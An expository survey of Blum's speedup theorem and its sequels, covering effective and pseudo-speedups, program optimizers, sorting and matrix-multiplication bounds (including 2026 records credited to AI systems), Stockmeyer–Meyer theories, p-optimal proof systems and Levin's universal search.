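Blum concluded in 1967 that no algorithm can turn each program for f into an R-faster one, but the corollary doesn't imply this. Suppose such an algorithm σ existed. Starting from a program p for f, it would produce the list p, σ(p), σ(σ(p)) and so on. By the corollary, there would be a program P for f such that no program on the list is R-faster than P. Applying σ to P would give a program R-faster than P, but it wouldn't be on the list, so there is no contradiction. The same would happen if we started a new list from σ(P). To contradict the corollary, we would need a single list that contains an R-faster program for every program that computes f. Applying σ to every program for f would produce these faster programs, but no algorithm lists exactly the programs for f.

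Blum admitted the mistake and proved the conclusion another way in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (1971). For all sufficiently large R and every computable function f that is defined on every input, no algorithm turns every program for f into an R-faster one. This rules out even an algorithm designed for one particular f by someone who knows everything about f.

A proof of this theorem by self-reference must make sure that the self-referring program computes f. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that computes σ(e) from its own text and then runs it. If e computed f, then σ(e) would be R-faster than e, which is impossible because e takes only slightly longer than σ(e). This shows only that e does not compute f, and σ has to work only for programs that do. Blum's own proof used specific properties of Turing machines and then carried the result over to other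 measures. Schnorr's 1974 book gives a proof that works for all Blum measures at once, using Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem, by which two programs can refer to each other's texts.

### Longer programs or more slow inputs

An algorithm can at least compute a bound on the length of the faster program for the functions constructed in the previous section, because writing down u and v takes only a few digits. The same is true of the functions with operator speedup that Meyer and Fischer constructed. In 1971 Robert Constable and Juris Hartmanis tried to construct a function with R-speedup for which no algorithm can compute such a bound, but van Emde Boas thought their proof incomplete.

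Helm and Young (1971), in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, succeeded with a stronger kind of speedup, and so answered a question of Blum's. For every program p that computes their function, there is another program q with

R(T(q, 0) + T(q, 1) + … + T(q, x+1)) ≤ T(p, x) for almost every x.

The faster program q can handle all inputs up to x+1 in less time than program p needs for x alone. But no algorithm can compute from p a bound on the length of such a program, even if q only has to be faster on x+1 than p is on x. The increase in length that the speedup requires outgrows every computable function. As far as van Emde Boas knew in 1975, it was still open whether the same can happen with self-composition speedup.

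A bound on the length of a faster program would be very useful if we also had a bound on the number of inputs on which it is not faster. According to the abstract of Blum's 1969 conference version, speedup becomes effective once one has a bound on the size of a program that is faster on all inputs. To allow for exceptions, suppose that one of the programs 0 to h−1 computes f and is faster than program i by the margin R on all but at most h inputs. From i and h we can construct a program C that does the following on input x.

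1. For as many steps as x has symbols, C tests the h candidates against program i on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. A candidate is too slow on an input if it doesn't finish within the time that the margin R allows. C strikes out every candidate that finishes in time with a different output from program i, and every candidate that is too slow on more than h inputs.
2. C runs the remaining candidates on x, with program i alongside. If they all finish and agree, C gives their common output. If they disagree, or if program i finishes first, C gives the output of program i.

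C never strikes out the good candidate, so whenever the remaining candidates agree, their answer is correct. C therefore computes f. It is also fast, because longer inputs allow longer tests, and from some length onwards C has struck out every candidate it ever will. Each remaining candidate is too slow on at most h inputs and agrees with program i on all others. On almost every input, C takes little more time than running h fast programs, and it is faster than program i by nearly the margin R.

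If an algorithm could compute a suitable h from each program for f, it could also compute a faster program, which Blum's theorem of 1971 rules out for large R. So no algorithm can bound both the length of a faster program and the number of inputs on which that program is too slow. Van Emde Boas reports this as a theorem of Schnorr's. It explains why a list of u + 1 candidates isn't enough to make speedup effective. The list bounds the length of the program, but the candidate with the right v remains slow until the last cancellation, and no one can compute when that happens.

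### Does speedup matter to a programmer?

Schnorr published this theorem in 1973 in *Does Computational Speedup Concern Programming?* The usual reason for answering no is that the faster program may be faster only on extremely large inputs. For the constructed functions, whether this is so depends on how the program stores the missing information. A program with the full table is efficient on practically all inputs, as van Emde Boas observes, but its length is unpredictable. A program that stores only the number v is short, but it is slow on an initial stretch of inputs, and the length of that stretch is unknown. By Schnorr's theorem, no other way of storing the information avoids this trade-off, and the same holds for every other function that has R-speedup for a sufficiently large R.

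Suppose a programmer will accept a faster program that is up to a thousand times as long as the old one and too slow on up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Infinitely many programs for f still have no R-faster program within these limits. If there were only finitely many such programs, one could raise the limits for those few and get a computable bound for all programs, which would contradict the theorem. The same argument applies to any other limits that can be computed from the program.

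The objection is therefore right that the speedup theorem can't guarantee anyone a usable program. It is wrong if it means that the faster programs are always useless. A particular program may well have a short alternative that is faster from fairly small inputs onward, and none of these theorems rules that out.

### Speedups that an algorithm can find

An algorithm can produce faster programs if the requirements on them are relaxed, for example by allowing mistakes on finitely many inputs. For the constructed functions, such a pseudo-speedup is easy to compute, because if program i computes f, the pseudo-speedup is the direct program for g_(i+1). If program 7 computes f, the direct program for g_8 is wrong on at most seven inputs, because the construction can cancel programs 0 to 6 but never program 7.

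Blum proved in 1971 that an algorithm can take a program for R and a program i for f and return a pseudo-speedup of program i by the margin R. It works whenever R is increasing and sufficiently large and every program for f has such a pseudo-speedup. The new program searches for a better one while it runs, and it can give only finitely many wrong answers before the search succeeds.

One can search over pairs (j, k), where k is the number of failures allowed for candidate j. A failure is an input on which j disagrees with program i or is too slow. On input x, the new program tests candidates for as many steps as the length of x and strikes out the pairs whose candidate has failed more than k times. It then runs the first remaining pair's candidate on x alongside program i and gives the output of whichever finishes first. For long enough inputs, it always chooses the same pair, which no test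 will ever strike out, so that pair's candidate is fast and correct on all but at most k inputs. Unlike program C above, the new program relies on a single candidate without confirmation from the others, so it can make mistakes.

Such a program may be of little use, because the obvious way to check one of its answers is to run the old program on the same input, which takes all the time we hoped to save. If the old program is program 7, we would know that at most seven of the new program's answers are wrong, but we would still have to run program 7 to check any one of them this way.

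The other way to weaken the requirement is to keep the answers correct but accept a speedup on infinitely many inputs instead of almost all. A program with such an infinitely-often speedup may be much slower than the original on other inputs, but running the two in parallel avoids most of this slowdown.

The halting problem provides a simple example. Let K be the set of all programs that stop when given their own text as input. Let p be a program that recognises K, meaning that it stops on every member of K and runs forever on everything else. For each number n, let dₙ be the program that runs p on its input for R(n) steps. If p has not stopped by then, dₙ stops, and if p has stopped, dₙ runs forever.

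Suppose dₙ receives its own text. If p stopped on that text within R(n) steps, dₙ would run forever and would not belong to K, so p would have accepted a non-member. Hence p does not stop within R(n) steps, so dₙ stops and belongs to K. Therefore p accepts dₙ, but only after more than R(n) steps.

The improved program first checks whether its input is the text of some dₙ, stopping at once if it is and running p otherwise. It still recognises K, because every dₙ belongs to K. The text of dₙ is only slightly longer than the digits of n, so for large n the improved program takes fewer than n steps on dₙ, while p takes more than R(n). An algorithm can construct the improved program from p and R. The same set K works for every R, whereas for any function that has a value on every input, some program is optimal when R is large enough.

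In *On complexity properties of recursively enumerable sets* (1973), Blum and Ivan Marques showed that an algorithm can speed up every program for f on infinitely many inputs if and only if the graph of f, the set of pairs of an input and its value, is subcreative. This condition is weaker than being creative. A set A that some program recognises is creative if an algorithm can find, for each program i, an input showing that i does not recognise the complement of A. Such an input either lies in A although i stops on it, or lies outside A although i runs forever on it. For K, the text of i is such an input. For a subcreative set, the algorithm need not name the input, as long as it produces a program that stops on that input as well as wherever i stops. According to van Emde Boas, most of the interesting undecidable theories in mathematics have a creative set of theorems, and for these theories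 the speedup is effective.

A speedup can exist even when no algorithm can find it in every case. Blum and Marques showed this for maximal sets. A maximal set has an infinite complement that no set recognised by a program can split into two infinite parts. Every program that recognises a maximal set has an infinitely-often speedup by any computable margin, but no algorithm finds that speedup in all cases. Marques proved in *On degrees of unsolvability and complexity properties* that other sets have no such speedup. Some of these sets are hard enough that a program given answers to any number of questions about membership in them could solve the halting problem. This refuted a conjecture that all sets with this property can be sped up.

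### Program optimizers

An optimizer, in the theoretical sense, is an algorithm that takes any program for a function in some class and returns an optimal program for the same function. A function with R-speedup has no R-optimal program, so an optimizer has nothing to return for it. Alton proved in the 1970s, in work that includes *Nonexistence of program optimizers in several abstract settings* (1976), that there is no general optimizer even when every function in the class has an optimal program.

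Zeugmann (1988) strengthened this result using a class of simple functions. Each function in the class is zero on almost every input, and its value at 0 is the number of a program that computes it. Every function in the class has an optimal program under a single overhead, and comparing the outputs at 0 of two programs for functions in the class shows whether they are equivalent. Yet no optimizer exists for the class, even one that need only return a weakly optimal program, which stays within the overhead R of every other program for the same function on infinitely many inputs. This confirmed Alton's conjecture that the absence of optimizers has causes other than the undecidability of program equivalence.

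For an ordinary overhead factor R, the proof starts from the functions that have some value b at 0 and are zero everywhere else. There is one computable time bound t such that each of these functions has a program that runs within t(x) steps on almost every input x. Suppose there were an optimizer ψ. The recursion theorem provides a program b that outputs its own number b on input 0. On every other input, with at most one exception, it outputs 0. To find the exception, b computes the program ψ(b) and looks for the first input k > 0 such that k steps are enough to compute ψ(b) and ψ(b) finishes on k within R(t(k)) steps. On input k, b gives a different output from ψ(b).

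The function computed by b belongs to the class whether or not an exception k exists, so ψ(b) must be defined. If k exists, ψ(b) gives the wrong output there. If not, ψ(b) takes more than R(t(x)) steps on almost every input x, although another program for the same function needs at most t(x). Either way, ψ(b) is not a weakly optimal program for the function.

Zeugmann also found classes that do have an optimizer. In one, each function is 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else, and the measure is the number of squares that a Turing machine visits on a work tape separate from its input and output tapes. Every such function has an optimal machine, which doesn't use its work tape at all. The optimizer runs the given program on 0, 1, 2 and so on until the output is 1, and then returns the optimal machine for the function that is 1 at that input.

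A more surprising class contains functions of unlimited difficulty. Again f(0) is the number of a program e that computes f, but now each later value records how long e took on the input before it, so that T(e, x) ≤ f(x+1) for every x. The measure must be one in which a program's cost is at least as large as the number it outputs, such as running time when a program writes the number n as n strokes. The optimizer only has to run the given program on input 0 and return program e. Any rival q must output f(x+1) on input x+1, and therefore

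T(e, x) ≤ f(x+1) ≤ T(q, x+1).

Program e thus needs no more time on any input than a rival needs on the next one. But Zeugmann proved that for every ordinary overhead R, the class contains a function without even a weakly R-optimal program. By the definition of weakly optimal, every program for that function, including e, has a rival that beats it by more than R on almost every input, so the function has R-speedup. Both results can hold because R-speedup compares the two programs on the same input, while the bound on e gives the rival the next input.

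A function whose only values are yes and no can't record running times in them. Zeugmann proved a much more restrictive result for such functions. It uses a stricter definition of optimality and requires that the overhead at x depend on the rival's running times only up to a computable limit. If a class has an optimizer of this kind, a single algorithm can list programs that stop on every input and that compute, among them, every function in the class. The functions in the class therefore can't be arbitrarily hard to compute.

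## Telling whether a given problem has a fastest algorithm

Blum constructed his function to have speedup, so its existence is no evidence about sorting, multiplication or any other problem that people want solved. No algorithm can settle the question for every problem, so each problem needs its own proof. Suppose an algorithm could tell, from any program for a computable function, whether the function has R-speedup. Take Blum's function f and any program k that needs no input, and let F(x) be f(x) if k is still running after x steps, and 0 if it has stopped. If k runs forever, F is the same function as f and has R-speedup. If k stops, F is 0 on almost every input. Some program then computes F with only a fixed number of steps beyond those for reading the input, which rules out the endless chain of ever faster programs that R-speedup requires. The supposed algorithm would therefore solve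 the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### Sorting

One way to prove that a problem has a fastest algorithm is to prove a lower bound that some algorithm matches. For sorting by comparisons, counting the possible orders shows that any method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up, in the worst case. Five numbers have 120 possible orders, and log₂ 120 is about 6.9, so the bound is seven.

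Merge sort can need eight comparisons to sort five numbers a, b, c, d and e, but seven are enough. A seven-comparison method starts by comparing a with b and c with d, then compares the larger numbers of the two pairs. Suppose the result is a < b < d and c < d. Two comparisons place e among a, b and d, starting with b. At most three of these sorted numbers are below d, so two more comparisons place c. No method that only compares numbers can use fewer than seven comparisons in the worst case.

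The counting bound is not always attainable. For twelve numbers the bound is 29 comparisons, but Mark Wells found by an exhaustive computer search in 1965 that 30 are necessary. For long lists the difference matters little. With 1,024 numbers, every method needs at least 8,770 comparisons for some orders, and merge sort never needs more than 9,217.

These bounds concern the worst case, and another program can do much better on particular lists. A program that first checks whether the list is already in order finishes such lists after n − 1 comparisons. No correct method can use fewer on any list, because it must compare each number directly with its neighbour in the final order. Merge sort is therefore R-optimal on every list if the allowed overhead is as large as R(m) = m² + 1.

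### Functions built to have a nearly best program

Blum's 1967 paper also contains the compression theorem, which provides functions of almost any difficulty that do have a nearly best program. The construction resembles the one for speedup, except that every program gets the same budget. Let t(x) be the running time of some fixed program, and define

f(x) = 1 + the largest output on x of any program numbered below x that halts within t(x) steps.

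If no such program exists, f(x) is 1. A program i that computes f must take more than t(x) steps on every x > i, since otherwise f(x) would be larger than the program's output. To compute f, we can run the fixed program to find t(x) and then run each of the x programs for at most t(x) steps.

For t(x) = 2^x, every program for f needs more than 2^x steps on almost every input. The direct method needs roughly x · (log x)² · 2^x steps, if simulating a program multiplies its running time by the square of its length, as on Levin's universal machine. At x = 1000, the lower bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and the direct method needs about 2¹⁰¹⁷. The direct program is R-optimal for R(m) = m², because its running time is far below the square of the lower bound, which is 2²⁰⁰⁰ at x = 1000.

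There is no speedup because skipping the early programs saves almost no time when the later ones have the same budget. The function t has to be a running time, because computing an arbitrary budget could take far longer than the budget itself. Diagonal constructions can produce very hard functions with or without a fastest program, depending on how the budgets vary from one program to the next, so a function's difficulty does not show whether it has one.

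### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes n³ multiplications if we compute each entry of the result separately. For 2 × 2 matrices A and B that means eight, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. The upper right entry of the result, for example, is A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Strassen obtains it as the sum of two products,

A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂,

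in which the unwanted term A₁₁B₂₂ cancels. Each of these products also contributes to another entry, which is how he saves one multiplication. The entries can themselves be matrices, so one can apply the method again to each of the seven products. For n = 1024, ten rounds reduce 8¹⁰ multiplications, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. The exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, about 2.807.

An identity that multiplies v × v matrices with r products gives the exponent log r / log v in the same way. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the infimum of all τ such that some algorithm uses at most a constant times n^τ arithmetic operations to multiply n × n matrices. The infimum of a set is the largest number that no member falls below, and it may not belong to the set. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that no single identity of Strassen's kind attains ω,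 so there is no best one (Monroe, 2009, *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*). For every algorithm that applies one identity recursively, a better identity gives an algorithm that is faster on all sufficiently large matrices, by a factor that grows without limit.

A recent family of algorithms makes this concrete. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, starts with products of polynomials. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A(z) by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P_(c+1). Pass multiplies A by the c differences P_j − zP_(j+1) instead, then multiplies the jth result by z^(j−1) and adds everything up. The terms in the middle cancel, leaving

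AP₁ − z^c · AP_(c+1).

For large enough c the two parts involve different powers of z. We can therefore read off AP₁ and recover the other products one after another from the differences. The powers between the two parts are unused, and Pass follows a construction of OpenAI's in placing a portion of one more product there. Thus c multiplications give c + 2 results, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating this in many variables and converting the outcome into matrix identities gives every exponent above

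(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c−1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This limit is 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1000. It is larger than 9/4 for every c. For large c the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the expression tends to 3/2 · 3/2 = 9/4.

Coppersmith and Winograd's theorem does not imply that matrix multiplication has no fastest program, because a program can change identities as the matrices grow. If it switches to the next identity only when the matrices are large enough to make the constant factor unimportant, its exponent approaches 9/4, and it eventually becomes faster than every algorithm that uses a single identity. The gains also differ from those in Blum's theorem, where each program has another that is faster by the same margin R, however far along the chain it is. In matrix multiplication, the exponents of successive algorithms get closer together.

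### Records found by people and by AI

Bill Gasarch lists the successive records for the exponent in his Computational Complexity post *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). The main ones are as follows.

| Date | Found by | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 |
| 2024 | Alman, Duan and four others | 2.371339 |
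| August 2026 | Google DeepMind, with AI | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, with AI | 2.25 |

The August record came from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI system for designing algorithms. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) explains that the system helped to design a better method for solving an optimization problem that the previous record-holders had set up. If the constant factors were equal, the new exponent would save about 0.2 per cent of the operations on matrices with a million rows, and the step to 2.25 would then make the calculation about five times as fast. But the constants are far from equal, and Pass describes those of his own algorithm as enormous.

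A record for one size of matrix need not improve the best known exponent. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs when applied twice. Used recursively, the new method gives an exponent of 2.792, which is lower than Strassen's 2.807 but far above the exponent Coppersmith and Winograd reached in 1990.

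OpenAI's bound of October 2026 was at first proved only for complex numbers, but within weeks mathematicians extended it to every field, meaning any number system with the usual four operations. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that some of them also showed that this kind of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4. This barrier applies to only one method of designing algorithms, so another method might do better. Lower bounds that apply to all algorithms were still very weak at the time. The best were constant multiples of n², such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², and many researchers expected ω to be 2.

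On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. The theorem concerns arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Any circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. For n = 10,000 this lower bound is 500 million, while the result has 100 million entries and the ordinary method uses a trillion multiplications.

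The proof assumes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 and derives a contradiction. It applies the algorithm to tensor networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, and whose parts each depend on at most three bits. A separate theorem shows that the complexity of such networks, per input bit, must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the word length. The assumed algorithm would make it possible to compress the networks repeatedly until their complexity fell below that minimum.

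OpenAI also wrote the proof that ω = 9/4 in the language of the proof checker Lean. This formal proof covers circuits without division, but Strassen had shown in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. In early December an outside group, Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through two separate checkers (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

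This lower bound lets us measure exactly how good a given algorithm is. An algorithm with exponent 2.26 is R-optimal among arithmetic circuits for R(m) = m^1.01 + 1, because any rival needs at least n^2.25/2 operations and 2.25 × 1.01 is more than 2.26. Better identities exist, but none is better by that margin. As in sorting, the result depends on which class of rivals is considered. Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that there is no such bound for Boolean circuits, which work on the binary digits of the entries. A method that exploits those digits might still come close to n² steps, although Gasarch reports that most experts would bet against it.

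### The fastest known algorithm and the fastest algorithm

In the month before the lower bound, the case for 9/4 as the exponent for matrix multiplication was partly aesthetic. Gasarch thought 2.371177 was too ugly to be the true exponent and 2.25 was pretty enough, and he planned to believe in 2.25 if nobody improved it within 23 days. He turned out to be right about matrices, but the same reasoning would have misled him about multiplying whole numbers.

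In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that two n-digit binary numbers can be multiplied in time proportional to n log n. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found such an algorithm in 2019, and n log n seemed a natural limit. In October 2026 OpenAI's model found an algorithm that takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, with κ = 2⁻⁸², and others soon raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴·³⁸. This improves on n log n by a factor of (log n)^κ. Even with the larger κ, and ignoring constant factors, the improvement reaches a factor of 2 only when log₂ n is about 2^21,300.

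No one will ever multiply numbers of that length, but the new algorithm refutes the claim that n log n is the best possible up to a constant factor. It doesn't refute the weaker claim with the overhead R(m) = m(log m)². Any rival takes at least n steps, since it has to read all n digits, and for large n, R(n) = n(log n)² exceeds any constant multiple of n log n.

The fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal of N values into its frequencies using on the order of N log N operations, had held the speed record for that task since the 1960s. OpenAI's model improved on it very slightly in October 2026. In November the model found a faster method and a matching lower bound, which together put the minimum number of linear gates (elementary steps that form weighted sums) at N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that tends to zero. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT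 HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound more shocking than the faster method.

Before such results, the usual evidence that an algorithm was optimal was that nobody had improved it. Gasarch gives an example in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a text he had written about two years before publishing it and by then called dated. The problem 3SUM is to decide whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. A clever algorithm takes on the order of n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most experts believed that no algorithm has a smaller exponent. Many people had tried and failed to find one. Some 15 to 20 other problems were equivalent to 3SUM, so a better exponent for one would give a better exponent for all. This equivalence adds to the number of failed attempts, but it doesn't prove that any of the problems is hard.

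### Decidable theories with endless special cases

For some problems of mathematical interest, every program can be replaced by another that is vastly better on infinitely many inputs. These problems include many decidable theories, in which a program can tell whether any given sentence is a theorem. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer discovered this in the early 1970s. Juris Hartmanis later found a short proof of the central step, which van Emde Boas published.

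Hartmanis's proof starts from an artificial set A of strings x#w, where x is the text of a Turing machine and w is any string. Let n be the length of x#w and |x| the length of x. We run machine x on x#w, allowing it 2ⁿ/|x| squares of tape. The string belongs to A unless the machine accepts it within that limit. (Van Emde Boas runs the machine on w alone, but the proof requires the whole string.) A universal machine needs about |x| squares for each square that machine x uses, so some program recognises A with about 2ⁿ squares.

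Let y be any machine that recognises A, and run it on a string y#w. If y stayed within its allowance, the string would belong to A exactly when y did not accept it, so y would give the wrong answer. So y exceeds its allowance on every string y#w, and all these strings belong to A. A new machine can check whether its input begins with y#, accept immediately if it does, and run y otherwise. On the infinitely many inputs that begin with y#, the new machine uses no work tape, while y uses more than 2ⁿ/|y| squares.

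The new machine has its own text y′ and wastes just as much memory on the strings y′#w, so we can improve it in the same way. Each improvement removes only one family of wasteful cases. None of these machines uses much less than 2ⁿ squares in the worst case, and the straightforward program is already close to the best. A program can therefore be nearly optimal in the worst case even though another program uses far less memory on infinitely many inputs.

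Stockmeyer and Meyer connected such sets with regular expressions, formulas that describe sets of strings. Their expressions allow choice, joining, repetition any number of times, and squaring, which joins two strings from the same set. Squaring lets short expressions describe long patterns. For example, if we start with "0 or 1" and square ten times, we get all strings of 1,024 binary digits. The problem is to decide whether an expression leaves out any string.

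Stockmeyer translated each string s into an expression that leaves out exactly the accepting computations of a fixed machine on s. If the machine recognises A, the expression leaves something out exactly when s belongs to A. Any program for the problem about expressions therefore gives a program for A. That program has some text y, and it wastes exponential memory on every string y#w. The translation needs very little memory, so the waste must come from the program for expressions. A better program checks whether an expression is the translation of some y#w and answers immediately if it is.

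Similar translations exist for many other theories, including Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed that deciding its sentences takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. According to van Emde Boas, each such theory has infinite sequences of trivial statements for which a given method provides only prohibitively long proofs. But the margin cannot be arbitrarily large, because the theories are decidable, and for a decidable problem some program is optimal once the overhead is large enough, as in the previous section.

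### Proof systems for tautologies

A propositional formula is a tautology if it is true whatever truth values its variables have, like "p or not p". A single assignment of values that makes a formula false shows that it is not a tautology. One can show that a formula is a tautology by checking every assignment, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. A problem in coNP is complete if one can translate every other problem in coNP into it in polynomial time.

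A propositional proof system is a polynomial-time program that takes a proposed proof and outputs the formula it proves. It must output only tautologies, and every tautology must have a proof. A system is p-optimal if, for every other system, a polynomial-time program can translate that system's proofs into its own. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured that no p-optimal system exists, which would mean that for every system, some other system has much shorter proofs of some tautologies.

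This conjecture is equivalent to a statement about speedup. Monroe compares programs only on inputs they should accept and lets them run forever on the others. A program is p-optimal if its running time is at most a polynomial in the length of the input and the running time of any other program for the same problem. A problem with no p-optimal program has superpolynomial speedup. Every known coNP-complete problem has such speedup exactly when no p-optimal proof system exists.

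Monroe adds a third equivalent condition, based on the halting problem. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next steps, and it accepts its input if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. The condition concerns a coNP-complete problem: given a nondeterministic machine N, an input x and a number t written as t strokes, decide whether N has no way to accept x within t steps. The condition is that for every program M that solves this problem, there is a machine N′ and an input x′ that N′ never accepts, for which M's running time on N′, x′ and t exceeds every polynomial in t.

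If the condition holds, Hartmanis's method gives a speedup. The improved program accepts at once whenever its input begins with N′ and x′, and otherwise runs M. Its answers are still correct, since N′ never accepts x′.

If the condition fails, there is a program M* that needs only polynomial time in t for each fixed pair that never accepts. We can then build a p-optimal program by running many candidates in parallel. When a candidate accepts after τ steps, the program must check that the candidate wrongly accepts no input of length up to τ within τ steps before trusting it. A nondeterministic machine can search for such an error by guessing it. Confirming that the search fails is a case of the problem, with the search machine as N, the candidate as x and a polynomial in τ as t. For a correct candidate, the search never succeeds, so M* confirms this in polynomial time. The combined program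 is therefore at most polynomially slower than any correct program. Levin's universal search needs no such step, because a verifier checks each answer directly.

Edward Hirsch and Dmitry Itsykson showed that allowing errors also changes the outcome. They constructed a randomised program for tautologies that is optimal in this sense among programs that may, with bounded probability, wrongly accept some formulas.

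Superpolynomial speedup for a coNP-complete problem would imply that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. If P and NP were equal, every coNP-complete problem would have a program that solves it in polynomial time, and such a program is p-optimal. The converse is unproven. Monroe argues for speedup by an analogy that he calls weak evidence. No program recognises all the machines that never halt, so perhaps no program is the best at recognising those that don't halt within t steps.

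A proof that P = NP would rule out superpolynomial speedup for tautologies, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether they have it. Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. A week earlier, Aaronson had written that he felt a proof was not far off, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved VP ≠ VNP, the corresponding statement for algebraic formulas and circuits.

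## Levin's universal search: fastest up to a constant factor when answers can be checked

Whether or not P equals NP, Levin's universal search is an explicit program that finds satisfying assignments for propositional formulas as fast as any other program, up to a constant factor that depends on the other program. It runs all programs side by side, checks their outputs and stops at the first correct answer.

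### Inversion problems

An inversion problem starts from a function g that a program can evaluate quickly. Given x, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x. If g multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, inverting it means factoring x. For x = 8,051, one solution is the pair 83 and 97, which is quicker to check than to find. Some values of x have several solutions, any of which will do, and some have none.

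Satisfiability can also be stated as the problem of inverting a function g. In *On Optimal Inverters*, Chen and Flum let g take a formula and a truth assignment. If the assignment makes the formula true, g returns the formula, and otherwise g runs forever. Inverting g on a formula therefore means finding an assignment that satisfies it. The verifier evaluates g on a proposed y and compares the result with x.

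Levin stated the theorem in 1973, in the two-page note that also contained his discovery of NP-complete problems. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, suggests that readers overlooked it partly because the note didn't describe the algorithm. Another Soviet researcher, Sazonov, later published an algorithm of his own. According to Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and was more interested in the NP-complete problems. Levin submitted both results in 1972, when trouble with the Soviet authorities threatened to cut off his access to journals.

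### Sharing time among all programs

Universal search runs every program, each written as a string of binary digits in a code where no program is the beginning of another. It gives program p a share of 2^(−l(p)) of all steps, where l(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million.

There is enough time for all these shares, as the following timetable shows. Number the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, write each number in binary, and read its digits from right to left, continuing with zeros. Each step belongs to the program whose text appears at the start of this reading. Program 011, for example, gets steps 6, 14, 22 and so on, whose binary forms end in 110. Two programs can never claim the same step, because one of them would have to be the beginning of the other. If no program's text appears, the step goes unused. Among any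 2^(l(p)) consecutive steps, exactly one belongs to p. (That the shares add up to at most 1 is known as Kraft's inequality.)

On input x, universal search works as follows.

1. At each step, it advances the program whose turn it is by one step.
2. When a program stops with an output y, its later turns go to the verifier, which checks y.
3. If y is correct, the search outputs y and stops. If y is wrong, the search drops the program.

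Let p be any program that finds a solution for x, let T(p, x) be its running time, and let V be the number of steps the verifier needs to confirm its answer. The search is finished once p has had T(p, x) + V turns, unless another program succeeds earlier. Since p gets one turn in every 2^(l(p)) steps,

time of universal search on x ≤ 2^(l(p)) · (T(p, x) + V).

The factor 2^(l(p)) doesn't depend on x. The bound holds for every p at once, including programs that nobody has thought of.

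Hutter describes a simpler schedule, due to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, that needs only a numbered list of programs. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so the order begins 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4. This is the timetable above with the codes 1, 01, 001 and so on. Program k first runs at step 2^(k−1) and then once every 2^k steps. If program 5 needs 1,000 steps including the check, it finishes at step 16 + 999 · 32 = 31,984. Hutter's general bound for a program k that needs t steps is slightly looser, at 2^k · t + 2^(k−1), which here gives 2⁵ · 1,000 + 2⁴ = 32,016.

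The simple schedule is very wasteful for programs far down the list, since program 1,000 has a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A better code can write the number 1,000 in about 20 bits, which reduces the factor to around a million times a constant. Hutter points out that the simple schedule still has the same asymptotic behaviour. The better search is itself a program on the list, so the simple one is slower by at most a large but fixed factor.

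Running infinitely many programs in parallel also requires storing the state of every unfinished run. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version that works in phases of length L = 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each phase runs every program p of length l(p) ≤ log₂ L bits from the beginning, for at most L · 2^(−l(p)) steps. By Kraft's inequality, a phase takes at most L steps, so that phase and all earlier ones together take fewer than 2L steps.

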